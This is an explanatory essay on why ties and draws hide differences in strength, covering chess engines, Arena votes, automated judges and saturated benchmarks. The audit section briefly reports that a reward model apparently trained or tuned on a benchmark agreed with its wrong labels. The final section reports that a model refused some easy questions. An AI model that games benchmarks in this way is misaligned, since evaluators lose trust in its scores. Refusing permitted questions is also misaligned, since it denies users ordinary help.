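In the last row, Stockfish 17's ordinary Elo lead is more than six times as large from biased openings as from balanced ones. The pair ratings from the two sets of openings are within a few points of each other in every row but the first. The model above would predict this if a change of opening multiplies both engines' odds of winning by about the same factor. The pair ratings differ more in ten-second games, where they are 155 and 185 at equal time.

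The table also shows that the earlier finding that extra time gains little at this level depends on the openings and the scale used. Doubling Stockfish 14's time from four minutes to eight gained it only 12 Elo points from balanced openings, but 42 from biased ones. On the pair scale, it gained about 50 points with either set. Thinking longer still improved Stockfish 14's play, but from balanced openings most of that improvement came in games it would have drawn anyway.

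Biased openings also reduce the number of games a test needs. *Fishtest Mathematics*, a page on the statistics behind Stockfish's testing system, explains that a model of five possible pair scores needs far fewer resources than a model of wins, draws and losses. Kai Laskos, in *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*, estimated that when balanced openings lead to at least 95% draws, unbalanced openings scored in pairs need about a tenth as many games for the same statistical significance. He called his data weak, but the larger experiment roughly supports his estimate. The number of games needed depends on the average lead per pair relative to its random variation, and the pair counts for Stockfish 17 and 14 imply that biased openings need about an eighth as many games as balanced ones. This holds both at equal time and when Stockfish 14 has eight times as long.

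### Measuring a lead in thinking time

Another way to avoid the problem of draws is to measure how many times as much time the weaker engine needs to match the stronger engine's score. This ratio, called the equivalent time odds, does not depend on how a rating formula treats draws. Stockfish's developers estimate that Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 when the newer engine has ten seconds, and about 16 times as much when it has a minute.

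The first figure lies within the tested range. Stockfish 14 trailed from both sets of openings when it had four times as much time as Stockfish 17. With six times as much, it led by 5 Elo points from balanced openings and trailed by 7 from biased ones. With eight times as much, it led from both.

The figure of 16 is a reasonable extrapolation, but it is less certain because the published tests stop at eight times, where Stockfish 17 was still ahead. Going from four times to eight cut Stockfish 17's pair rating by about 50 points, to about 50. Another doubling, to 16 times, would bring the engines level if it had the same effect.

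Part of the rise from 6 to 16 reflects the lower value of extra time in the long games, so it does not mean that the newer engine's lead has nearly tripled. Doubling Stockfish 14's time allowance from four times to eight gained it about 60 points of pair rating in the short games and 50 in the long ones, so it needs more doublings in the long games to make up the same deficit. The deficit was also larger in the long games, by 50 points from balanced openings and 36 from biased ones. Both changes raise the equivalent time odds, while the growing number of draws from balanced openings lowers the Elo gap.

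For people who analyse games with an engine, time odds may be the more useful measure. According to the Stockfish 17 announcement, users upgrading from Stockfish 14 could analyse at least six times faster with roughly the same quality. They would notice that improvement even if they never played a match.

Results with biased openings are mixed on whether 20% more time helps newer versions less. In the five-second tournament mentioned earlier, the gain from extra time with these openings fell from 38 Elo points for version 7 to about 25 for version 15. But those ratings depended on results against all the other versions, many of them far weaker. Direct matches, a cleaner comparison, showed no clear trend. When every version from 5 to 17.1 played a copy of itself that had 20% more time, the gain was between 28 and 39 points, with margins of error of up to 10 points. Those matches used openings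 in which pairs of games with one win each were about as common as pairs with two draws.

### Progress in recent releases

Stockfish's developers now report the results of each major release in game pairs as well as Elo points. Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 16 and won up to 4.5 times as many pairs as it lost. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17 and won four times as many pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many. The newer version therefore won up to about 82%, about 80% and at least 75% of the decided pairs, respectively.

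Those gains are steadier than the slowdown in Computer Chess Index's ratings suggests. Its ratings rose by only 20 to 44 points between versions 16 and 18, depending on the time limit, while the developers' best results for the same two steps add up to 92 points. The tests used different opponents, and probably different openings. The comparison is therefore loose, but it is still a reason not to treat a flattening rating list as proof that the programs have stopped improving.

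### Draw rates at the Top Chess Engine Championship

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is an online tournament whose two best engines meet in a final match, the superfinal. The superfinal's draw rate has fallen by more than half since 2019, although the engines have become much stronger. According to My TCEC Experience's *Season 10, superfinal stats* (2017), 76% of the superfinal games were draws in season 10, which ended in 2017. The table below shows later superfinals that Stockfish won, with results from Chessdom. Leela is Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large neural network.

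| Season and end date | Opponent | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Elo gap | Share of decided games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11, April 2018 | Houdini | 20, 78, 2 | 63 | 91% |
| 14, February 2019 | Leela | 10, 81, 9 | 3 | 53% |
| 24, April 2023 | Leela | 20, 64, 16 | 14 | 56% |
| 27, January 2025 | Leela | 35, 47, 18 | 60 | 66% |
| 28, September 2025 | Leela | 36, 43, 21 | 53 | 63% |
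| 29, April 2026 | Reckless | 41, 36, 23 | 63 | 64% |

The draw rate in these 100-game matches fell from 81% in season 14 to 36% in season 29, mainly because the organisers made the openings more biased.

According to TCEC's FAQ on openings, which predates the most recent seasons, closely matched engines with long thinking times would draw nearly 90% of their games from unbiased openings. The organisers therefore use little or no bias in the lower leagues, where engines differ more in strength, and more bias in each league above. For the superfinal, Jeroen Noomen selects 50 openings, and each engine plays both sides of every one. At the time, he aimed for a draw rate of 65% to 80%. Engines that choose their own openings also tend to repeat themselves. In one 100-game test, 88 games fell into five categories of opening.

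Finding suitable positions has become harder. Noomen (2024), in *TCEC 27 superfinal book*, recalls that his usual method stopped working in season 25, when about half of his openings were much more or much less favourable than he had expected. His computer was no longer fast enough to judge them. For season 26, a collaborator with faster hardware analysed several hundred candidates, and most of those Noomen chose had evaluations between 0.82 and 1.01. For season 28, Noomen (2025), in *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book*, reports that Stockfish and Leela each analysed every candidate for several minutes on a computer running 512 threads. Most of the openings selected were between 0.90 and 1.10, which he describes as the edge between a win and a draw.

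The older FAQ gives evaluations of about 0.15 to 0.20 for the normal starting position and 0.50 to 0.80 for a typical opening in the Premier League, the stage before the superfinal. Those numbers come from engines used before Stockfish changed its scale, so they don't show exactly how much more biased the openings have become.

The superfinals alone cannot fully separate the effect of openings from that of engines, because both changed from season to season, but the direction of each effect is fairly clear. Stronger engines should draw more often from the same openings, and the FAQ predicted that draws would become harder to avoid. In the Stockfish experiment, the same two engines at the same time limit were level in 62% of game pairs from balanced openings but only 15% from biased ones, so openings alone can have an effect of this size. There is a smaller hint of this in Season 19, where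 Stockfish and Leela were level after 51 games and Stockfish pulled away as the openings became more unbalanced.

The engines' playing styles may also affect the draw rate. Reckless, Stockfish's opponent in season 29, is a newcomer that Chessdom describes as aggressive and unconventional. It may have produced more decisive games than Leela would have from the same openings.

A lower draw rate did not necessarily make the matches more decisive. Stockfish beat Houdini in season 11 and Reckless in season 29 by the same score, 59 to 41, although the first match had 78 draws and the second had 36. Many of the additional wins in season 29 cancelled out. Chessdom's *stockfish with a solid lead at the tcec superfinal halfway mark* lists the first 25 pairs of games in that match. Stockfish won eight pairs, Reckless won one, and 16 were level. In 11 of the level pairs each engine won a game, so 22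 of the 31 decisive games had no effect on the margin.

The same thing happened in season 28. Stockfish won 19 pairs, Leela won five, and 26 were level, based on the account in My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). In 16 of the level pairs, each engine won one game. One of the pairs Stockfish won included a game that Leela lost on time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug.

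In season 10, only three openings led to two White wins. Those six wins cancelled out, leaving 18 of the match's 24 decisive games, so at most 18 of its 50 pairs (36%) can have had a winner. The share was 48% in season 28 and 36% in the first half of season 29, so it has changed far less than the draw rate. An opening so biased that both engines win with the better side reduces the number of draws by two without helping to decide the match.

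### Unequal points for draws

As another remedy, correspondence chess has tried giving the two players unequal points for some draws. The need is greater there than in engine tournaments. In *ELO rating*, a Lichess forum thread, one user counted 136 draws and one decisive game in the ICCF's 2024 World Candidates tournament.

Chess could award three quarters of a point, instead of half, to a player who stalemates the opponent by leaving them with no legal move but not in check. A player with an advantage too small to win could then play for stalemate, and two players who currently draw every game might get different scores. Unlike a biased opening, this rule would work from the normal starting position and would not require a second game with colours reversed.

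One objection is that the new scoring changes what players are trying to achieve, so a match would measure skill at a slightly different game. Currently, a defender who knows that an endgame is a draw can aim for stalemate without losing any points. Under the new scoring, the same defence would lose a quarter of a point, so some established opening and endgame play would no longer be correct. Existing endgame tables, which sort positions into wins, draws and losses, would not contain enough information to find the best move.

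Grading draws might not remove the ceiling either. Chess with graded draws would still have a fixed value. If that value were an equal draw, sufficiently strong players would again draw almost every game. If it favoured White, a fair contest would require them to play each other with both colours, and each pair of games would end level.

### The case for balanced openings

An objection to all these remedies is that if the contest people care about starts from a balanced position, the small gap measured from balanced openings is the relevant one. A player who has to start from the normal position gains nothing from an engine's ability to win positions that never arise. TCEC's FAQ includes the question of why anyone should distort chess if it is naturally prone to draws.

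The organisers say they use biased openings to find a deserving champion and keep their audience. They argue that if 95 of 100 games are draws and the champion wins three of the other five, the title may depend on luck. Biased openings give the better engine more chances to pull ahead. That is a good reason to use them to identify the stronger engine, but they do not increase that engine's advantage in an ordinary game.

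From balanced openings, that advantage can be very small. In the one-minute games, Stockfish 17 scored about 60 points out of 100 against Stockfish 14. When the older engine had eight minutes, the score was about 51 to 49, even though Stockfish 17 won three times as many pairs as it lost. Commenting on Lichess discussions of engine strength, the forum user who counted the correspondence results similarly said that, with three minutes a move, an opponent would have to be more than 200 points below the top of TCEC's rating list to lose to Stockfish even occasionally from a balanced position.

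The Elo gaps of 164 and 72 points between Stockfish 17 and 14 each correctly predict the score under their own conditions, and neither is more the true difference than the other. Pohl's openings are designed to make small differences visible, and another set could produce a larger or smaller gap. The figure to use for predicting a match is one measured with the openings that match will use. The ratio of pairs won to pairs lost and the equivalent time odds are better guides to whether the older engine has caught up, and both show that it has not.

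A stronger system can save resources even if it wins few additional games. For example, Stockfish 17 could match the quality of Stockfish 14's one-minute games in about a sixth of the time.

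## What does a tie between two language models mean?

A tie in an arena is one person's opinion of two answers, unlike a draw in chess, which the rules define. The vote alone does not show whether the models are equally good or the request was too easy to reveal a difference between them.

### From a vote to a rating

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how voting works on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), the best-known arena. A visitor writes a request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which are for choosing A, choosing B, declaring a tie, or rejecting both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, so their reputations cannot affect it.

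Visitors cast about 1.8 million of these votes between May 2023 and August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% and "both are bad" another 17.0%, so more than a third of the votes had no winner. In nearly half of those, the voter rejected both answers.

Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena's *FAQ* compares to the Elo system. Each language model has a strength, and a model with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a/(a + b). The formula has no term for ties, so its users have to decide how to count them. Chen and colleagues count both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. Tang and colleagues describe an equivalent method that Arena has used, which counts a draw as both a win and a loss. Under either method, a tie between two excellent answers has the same effect on the ratings as a tie between two useless ones.

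Suppose one model leads another by 20 rating points, which gives it an expected score of 52.9%. If 35% of the votes have no winner, those votes add 17.5 percentage points to each model's score. The stronger model must therefore win about 35.4% of the votes and lose 29.6%. That is 54.4% of the votes with a winner, so its lead would be 31 points if the ratings ignored ties.

### Two formulas for ties

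Statisticians have long had better ways to handle ties than splitting them in half. In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed that judges call a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. Their formula adds a number θ, which is at least 1, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = a/(a + θb)

P(B wins) = b/(b + θa)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If θ is 1, ties never happen, and the larger θ is, the bigger the difference judges need before they pick a side.

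Roger Davidson's 1970 model, which came up earlier in connection with Elo's treatment of draws, instead adds a term for the tie itself:

P(A wins) = a/(a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab)/(a + b + ν√(ab))

Here ν sets how common ties are, and Elo's updating rule corresponds to ν = 2.

We can compare the two by setting both so that equal models tie in 35% of votes, which requires θ = 2.077 and ν = 1.077. If one model is then three times as strong as the other, Davidson's tie term is 1.077 × √3, or about 1.87. The denominator is 3 + 1 + 1.87 = 5.87, so the chance of a tie is 1.87/5.87, or 32%.

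| Ratio of strengths | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 32.5%, 35.0%, 32.5% | 32.5%, 35.0%, 32.5% |
| 3 to 1 | 59.1%, 27.1%, 13.8% | 51.1%, 31.8%, 17.0% |
| 10 to 1 | 82.8%, 12.6%, 4.6% | 69.4%, 23.6%, 6.9% |

Under both formulas, ties are most likely when two models are equally strong and become rarer as the gap widens, though slowly at first. With the same settings, a lead equivalent to 100 Elo points lowers the tie rate from 35% to about 32 or 33%, and a 200-point lead lowers it to between 25 and 27%. A high tie rate is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally strong, even if one of these formulas is exactly right.

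Statisticians have since extended the Rao–Kupper formula by giving each pair of models its own threshold. The formula can then predict more ties between two models that tend to give similar answers than between two equally rated models with different styles.

### Easy requests or equal models?

Tang and colleagues doubt that ties are much evidence that two models are equally good. They studied three sets of votes from Arena: 106,000 comparisons of 55 text models, 24,000 of 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 of 17 models that interpret images. They went through each set in the order the votes were cast, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. They did this once with ties changing the ratings and once with ties leaving them unchanged.

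Predictions improved when ties did not change the ratings, even though the systems still had to predict ties. The average relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (a chess rating system that also tracks uncertainty) and 0.5% for TrueSkill (designed by Microsoft researchers to match Xbox players). The gains were small. Elo's accuracy on the search comparisons, for example, rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. But Tang and colleagues also tried skipping the same number of updates at random, which made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from using fewer votes.

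Ties may still contain information about strength despite this result. Elo assumes that equal rivals tie half the time, and handling ties badly can be worse than ignoring them. TrueSkill, the only one of the four with a built-in threshold for draws, gained least from leaving them out. Tang and colleagues did not test the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, either of which might have used the ties better.

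In their second experiment, they looked for what does predict a tie. They had a language model, GPT-4.1, rate the requests in a sample of 3,000 text comparisons from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on requests rated 0 for difficulty as on other requests, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity, meaning they had an objective answer. If 35% of other requests led to ties, about 48% of the very easy ones would.

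Above the lowest rating, difficulty had no clear effect on how often models tied. One possible reason is that the draws in this study seem to include "both are bad" votes. Draws made up 30 to 40% of each dataset, close to the 36% that Chen and colleagues found for ties and "both are bad" votes combined. As requests get harder, cases where both models succeed should become rarer and cases where both fail more common, which could leave the total number of draws about the same. The difficulty labels are another weakness, because they are GPT-4.1's judgments rather than measurements of how often models fail.

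Tang and colleagues found little connection between ties and the rating gap. Ties were slightly rarer only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. This challenges the standard formulas less than it seems to, because with the settings used above, they predict that a 100-point lead makes ties 0.91 to 0.94 times as likely as between equals. The study sorted the gaps by percentile, so the size of the effect it should have found depends on how many points separated the models.

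*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a clearer relationship by comparing pairs of models instead of individual votes. Among Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the tie rate fell as the stronger model's share of those votes rose, with a correlation of -0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs, but 21.1% for close pairs, in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes.

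The two findings are compatible. Many of Lee's pairs were unevenly matched. In the main sample, the stronger model of the median pair won 82% of the decisive votes. A gap that varies so widely between pairs can affect the tie rate. Averaging many votes for each pair also removes much of the variation between requests, which dominates when votes are analysed one at a time. So the request may explain most of the variation between individual votes, while the gap explains why some pairs of models tie more than others.

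### Have ties become more common?

Votes on models that never changed help test whether better models make ties more common, because any trend in those votes must have another cause. Chen and colleagues had 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed model versions. The tie rate for a given pair stayed flat, with an estimated change of -0.09 percentage points a month (standard error 0.22).

For the same pairs of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen between those periods, and their overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

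Chen and colleagues attribute this to voters becoming harder to please as they got used to better AI. The trend remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of requests, and it also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart. The data identify voters by network address, so a "voter" may sometimes be several people. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The data don't show whether voters raised their standards or merely noticed more flaws. They also don't include the text of the requests, so the controls may have missed some change in what people asked.

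The stronger model's share of the decisive votes averaged 66.5% in 2024, with an estimated trend of zero. Computer chess showed the same pattern, where fewer games had a winner but the better-equipped side won about the same share of those games. Here, however, the judges changed and the competitors did not.

A fall in the share of decisive votes can make unchanged models look more equal. Suppose 70% of the votes on a pair are decisive at first and 56% are later, a fall about as large as the trend implies for the first seven and a half months of 2024. If the stronger model wins 66.5% of the decisive votes throughout, its win margin falls from 23 points to 18. If each vote for neither counts as half a win for each model, its rating lead falls from about 82 points to 65.

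Models across the site improved a great deal. A typical model from August 2024 would have had an expected score of 78% against one from May 2023. But voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%), because their standards rose roughly as much as the answers improved.

### How close are the leading models?

By late 2026, the rating gaps between the top models were small. On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 text models, with ratings based on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points.

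| Rank | Rating | Leader's lead | Leader's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| 10 | 1,501 | 26 | 53.7% |
| 15 | 1,493 | 34 | 54.9% |

The leaderboard publishes ratings and vote totals but no tie rates, so splitting these expected scores into wins and losses requires an assumption about the tie rate. If 35% of votes still have no winner, the leader beats the tenth-placed model in about 36% of comparisons and loses in about 29%.

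Large differences in cost had little effect on these ratings. The median task cost 46 cents with Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting, which scored 1,502, and about one cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 1,498. A four-point lead gives an expected score of 50.6%, which implies that users would prefer the more expensive answer only about one percentage point more often than the cheaper one. Cost is only a rough guide to compute, since it also reflects what each company chooses to charge. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, numbered 4.6, 4.7 and 5.5, were within six points of each other at the same setting. Either the newer versions are hardly better at everyday chat, or their improvements seldom show in the answers that people compare.

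A tie in rank is different from a tied vote. For each model, Arena reports a "rank spread", the best and worst rank the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the models' ratings. Two models with overlapping spreads may be tied only because too few people have voted. More votes would narrow the spreads but would not make individual voters less likely to call a tie.

Small leads take many votes to confirm. If the stronger model's share of decisive votes exceeds one half by δ, Lee calculates that a direct comparison needs about 2.63/δ² decisive votes to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 35% of votes undecided, a 20-point rating lead requires about 1,300 decisive votes, or 2,100 votes in all. A seven-point lead, like the one between first and second place, requires about 11,000 decisive votes, or 17,000 in all. Arena can confirm a lead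 with fewer direct comparisons because it also uses each model's results against other opponents. Lee warns more generally that a comparison often finds no significant winner because the test was too small, not because the models are equal.

### Would harder requests separate them?

If easy requests hide differences between models, harder ones should reveal them. In November 2025 the site then called LMArena introduced a ranking based only on the hardest requests from expert users. Its *Studying the Frontier* compared a broad group of 139 models, all rated above 1,300, and found that some with similar general ratings were far apart in the expert ranking. Part of that difference may come from a change in judges rather than from harder requests, since the people who write the expert requests also vote on the answers.

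The gap between leaders can also narrow in a specialist category. On requests about software and IT services in November 2026, Arena rated the top two models 1,549 and 1,548, a lead of one point instead of seven.

Lee also examined votes on code that people could run before judging it. In 41% of model pairs, neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes, compared with 18% of well-sampled pairs in ordinary chat. The difference may partly reflect which models took part, but seeing whether a program worked did not guarantee a decisive result. People also care about readability and design, and may disagree about them.

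Choosing the questions in advance can also help by making voters' preferences vary less from one question to the next. Lee found that they varied about a third less on MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured questions, than on Arena. With 50 votes per pair, the typical comparison on MT-Bench gave a clearer statistical result. Lee concludes that curated questions produce larger margins, but this depends on the measure. Across all the pairs in the two samples, the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench, where the stronger model won 78.5% of the decisive votes, compared with 82% on Arena. The samples included only 15 pairs from MT-Bench and 34 from Arena, so these medians are not precise enough to show which produces larger margins.

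Curated questions also measure something different. Difficult programming questions help a developer find out which of two models is better at difficult programming. But a large gap on harder requests matters little to a company choosing a model to answer routine customer emails, if its customers see no difference between the two models' replies.

### Can automated judges do better?

Developers often replace human voters with a language model, which can compare far more answers. These judges also produce ties, some of which come from how the developer asks for the verdict.

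*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail (2026)* reports that when GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different scores and gave identical ones to 67% of the pairs. The researchers then showed GPT-5 both answers together and asked which was better, still allowing a tie. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied although a reference judgement favoured one answer. GPT-5 now picked a side in 97.9% of those pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. It could therefore often tell the answers apart, and most of these ties came from the coarse scoring.

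Direct comparison does not always remove ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models compared how relevant two texts were to a search query, and called a tie in about 24% to over 45% of cases. Ties were more common when the difference in relevance was small. When the judges chose a text, even the least accurate judge was right more than 85% of the time. But they were about equally confident in their right and wrong choices, so a developer could not use their confidence to find the mistakes.

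Automated judges agree less well with people on matters of taste or argument. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) gave 12 open-weight models pairs of arguments and asked them to choose the better one or call a tie. The best model's agreement with human choices was 0.493 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from the human choices, since only one person judged each pair and another might have chosen differently.

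Adding more automated judges may not help much either, because they can make the same mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbots' answers, combined the verdicts of eight language models by majority vote. The combined verdict matched human preferences less well than a single small model trained on human choices did.

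## What happens to a lead when a test is nearly solved?

Voters' taste doesn't affect scores on a test with an answer key, but strong models' scores still get closer together as they near the maximum. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use, has a formula for how quickly this happens.

### From ability to percent correct

Item response theory treats every answer as a contest between a test-taker and a question. In its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, a test-taker of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b with probability

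1/(1 + e^(-(θ - b)))

On a graph, this is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply where ability is close to difficulty and flattens towards 0% and 100%. It is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent, and one unit of ability equals 174 Elo points. An extra unit always multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.7, but how much it raises the score depends on where the model is on the curve. In the table below, one model is always one unit ahead of the other, and all the questions on a test are equally difficult.

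| Ability minus difficulty (weaker, stronger) | Scores | Gap in score | Weaker model's errors for each error by the stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -0.5, 0.5 | 38%, 62% | 24 points | 1.6 |
| 1, 2 | 73%, 88% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| 4, 5 | 98.2%, 99.3% | 1 point | 2.7 |

Near the top of the curve, the gap in score has almost vanished, yet the weaker model still makes 2.7 times as many errors.

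A gap of one point is also hard to detect. On 500 questions, one model in the bottom row would make about nine errors and the other about three. The true gap is 1.1 points, but the measured gap would have a standard error (how much it varies by chance) of 0.7 points. A gap has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant at the usual 5% level, so a 500-question test would detect this lead only a little more than a third of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 2,000 questions, compared with about 80 for the models in the top row.

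Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so only some of the questions can separate the leaders. If the best models always get the same 450 of 500 questions right, only the other 50 can show which of them is better.

### How quickly do tests saturate?

Many tests stop distinguishing the best models within two years. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error, then converted the result, R, into a saturation index, e^(-R²). The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation. It was 0.7 or more, which they call high, for 29 of the 60. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this rise with age could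 be due to chance.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so 500 questions counted as 22. If the two models in the bottom row of the table above were the best and fifth-best on a 500-question test, the test's index would be 0.89, but using the real number of questions would make it 0.07. When they used the full numbers, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. Their study is therefore better evidence of how tests rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

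Larger tests were less saturated, as their smaller standard errors would suggest. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

Leading models can score almost the same on a nearly solved test such as GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The *GPQA Diamond* page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists the top three scores in September 2026 as 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The difference between first and third is one and a half questions, averaged over repeated runs. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models.

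Models can also tie without being near a ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each, has produced both kinds of tie. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, so a better system could have beaten them. In 2026, models from two Chinese companies got full marks, which no system could have beaten. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports the result for Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, and *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌* (Zhong, 2026) reports Huawei's.

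Two systems can both get full marks on six problems and still differ greatly in ability. Suppose one solves 90% of problems at this level and the other solves 99%. The first gets all six right 53% of the time and the second 94%, so both get full marks in half of all Olympiads, although the first misses ten times as many problems. The 2026 entries were also different kinds of system. According to Zhong, Huawei used an agent built for competitions instead of a general-purpose model.

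### Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

A model that answers every question correctly will often score below 100%, because some entries in the answer key are wrong or some questions have more than one defensible answer. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that errors affect 6.49% of questions in MMLU, a widely used test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. It also cites a practical limit of about 96% on ArabicMMLU, a similar test in Arabic, because of wrong answer keys.

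Such errors can hide even the ratio of the models' mistakes, which remains visible when the curve flattens. Suppose that 6% of a test's questions have wrong keys, and that the two models from the bottom row of the earlier table are marked wrong on all of them. Their scores fall from 99.3% and 98.2% to 93.4% and 92.3%. The weaker model now seems to make only 1.2 times as many errors as the stronger, instead of 2.7 times, because most of the apparent errors come from the wrong keys.

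*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six physics benchmarks, found that this had happened on a large scale. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed problems in their own subfields. For three benchmarks based on published exercises and exams, they examined 152 cases in which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They attributed only four to errors by the model. In one of the others, the grading program rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key gave the same quantity as √6P/18.

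The other three benchmarks contain original questions by experts. The reviewers repaired or removed faulty questions, corrected the answers and marked the models again.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% to 78.7% | 41.0% to 64.9% | 6.3, 13.8 points |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% to 87.2% | 50.5% to 78.1% | 10.5, 9.2 points |
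| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% to 87.5% | 17.7% to 54.6% | 14.6, 32.9 points |

The gap between the two models more than doubled on two of the three benchmarks. Faulty marking had lowered both models' scores and hidden part of the stronger model's lead. The evidence from HLE-Physics is weaker, because the reviewers examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, and removing the faulty ones favours that model. On CritPt, which does not have this problem, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed problems before the reviewers changed any wording, so most of its improvement came from the change in how its answers were evaluated.

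Tests written by experts can still contain many errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that can take a mathematician hours or days. It once estimated from a sample that about 5% of the problems had errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* raised that figure to 42%, after an audit that led to 135 corrections and 12 removals. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed similar.

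Corrections can change rankings too. *Jais 3* notes that errors in MMLU affect the order of models in the worst-affected subjects. In *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), a study of how to find flawed questions, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place on one benchmark after revision.

Checking every question takes a lot of work, so most audits start with the ones that strong models get wrong. These audits are therefore better at finding marks that a model unfairly lost than marks it unfairly gained. *Jais 3* acknowledges that its own audit cannot detect a flawed question if all the selected models gave the expected answer. A model might give that answer because it learned the answer key in training.

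A higher score can be a bad sign when it exceeds what a correct model could achieve. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes a possible case. Land used the theory to flag suspicious questions, and 81% of them had wrong or subjective answers, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. One leading reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land considers this consistent with the model having been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it.

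### Requiring the right answer every time

A nearly solved test can separate models again if they must answer each question correctly several times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers per question from each of 18 models, then estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

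The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The table compares three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 answers right | All 16 answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
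| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 90.9% | 100% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points on a single try to 29.4 when all 16 answers must be right. On the ability scale from item response theory, the lead grows much less, from 1.5 units to 2.0. More than half of the widening in points therefore comes from moving both models to a steeper part of the curve that relates ability to score, as a harder test would. Refusals explain some of the rest, because Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time and one refusal makes the whole set of 16 count as a failure.

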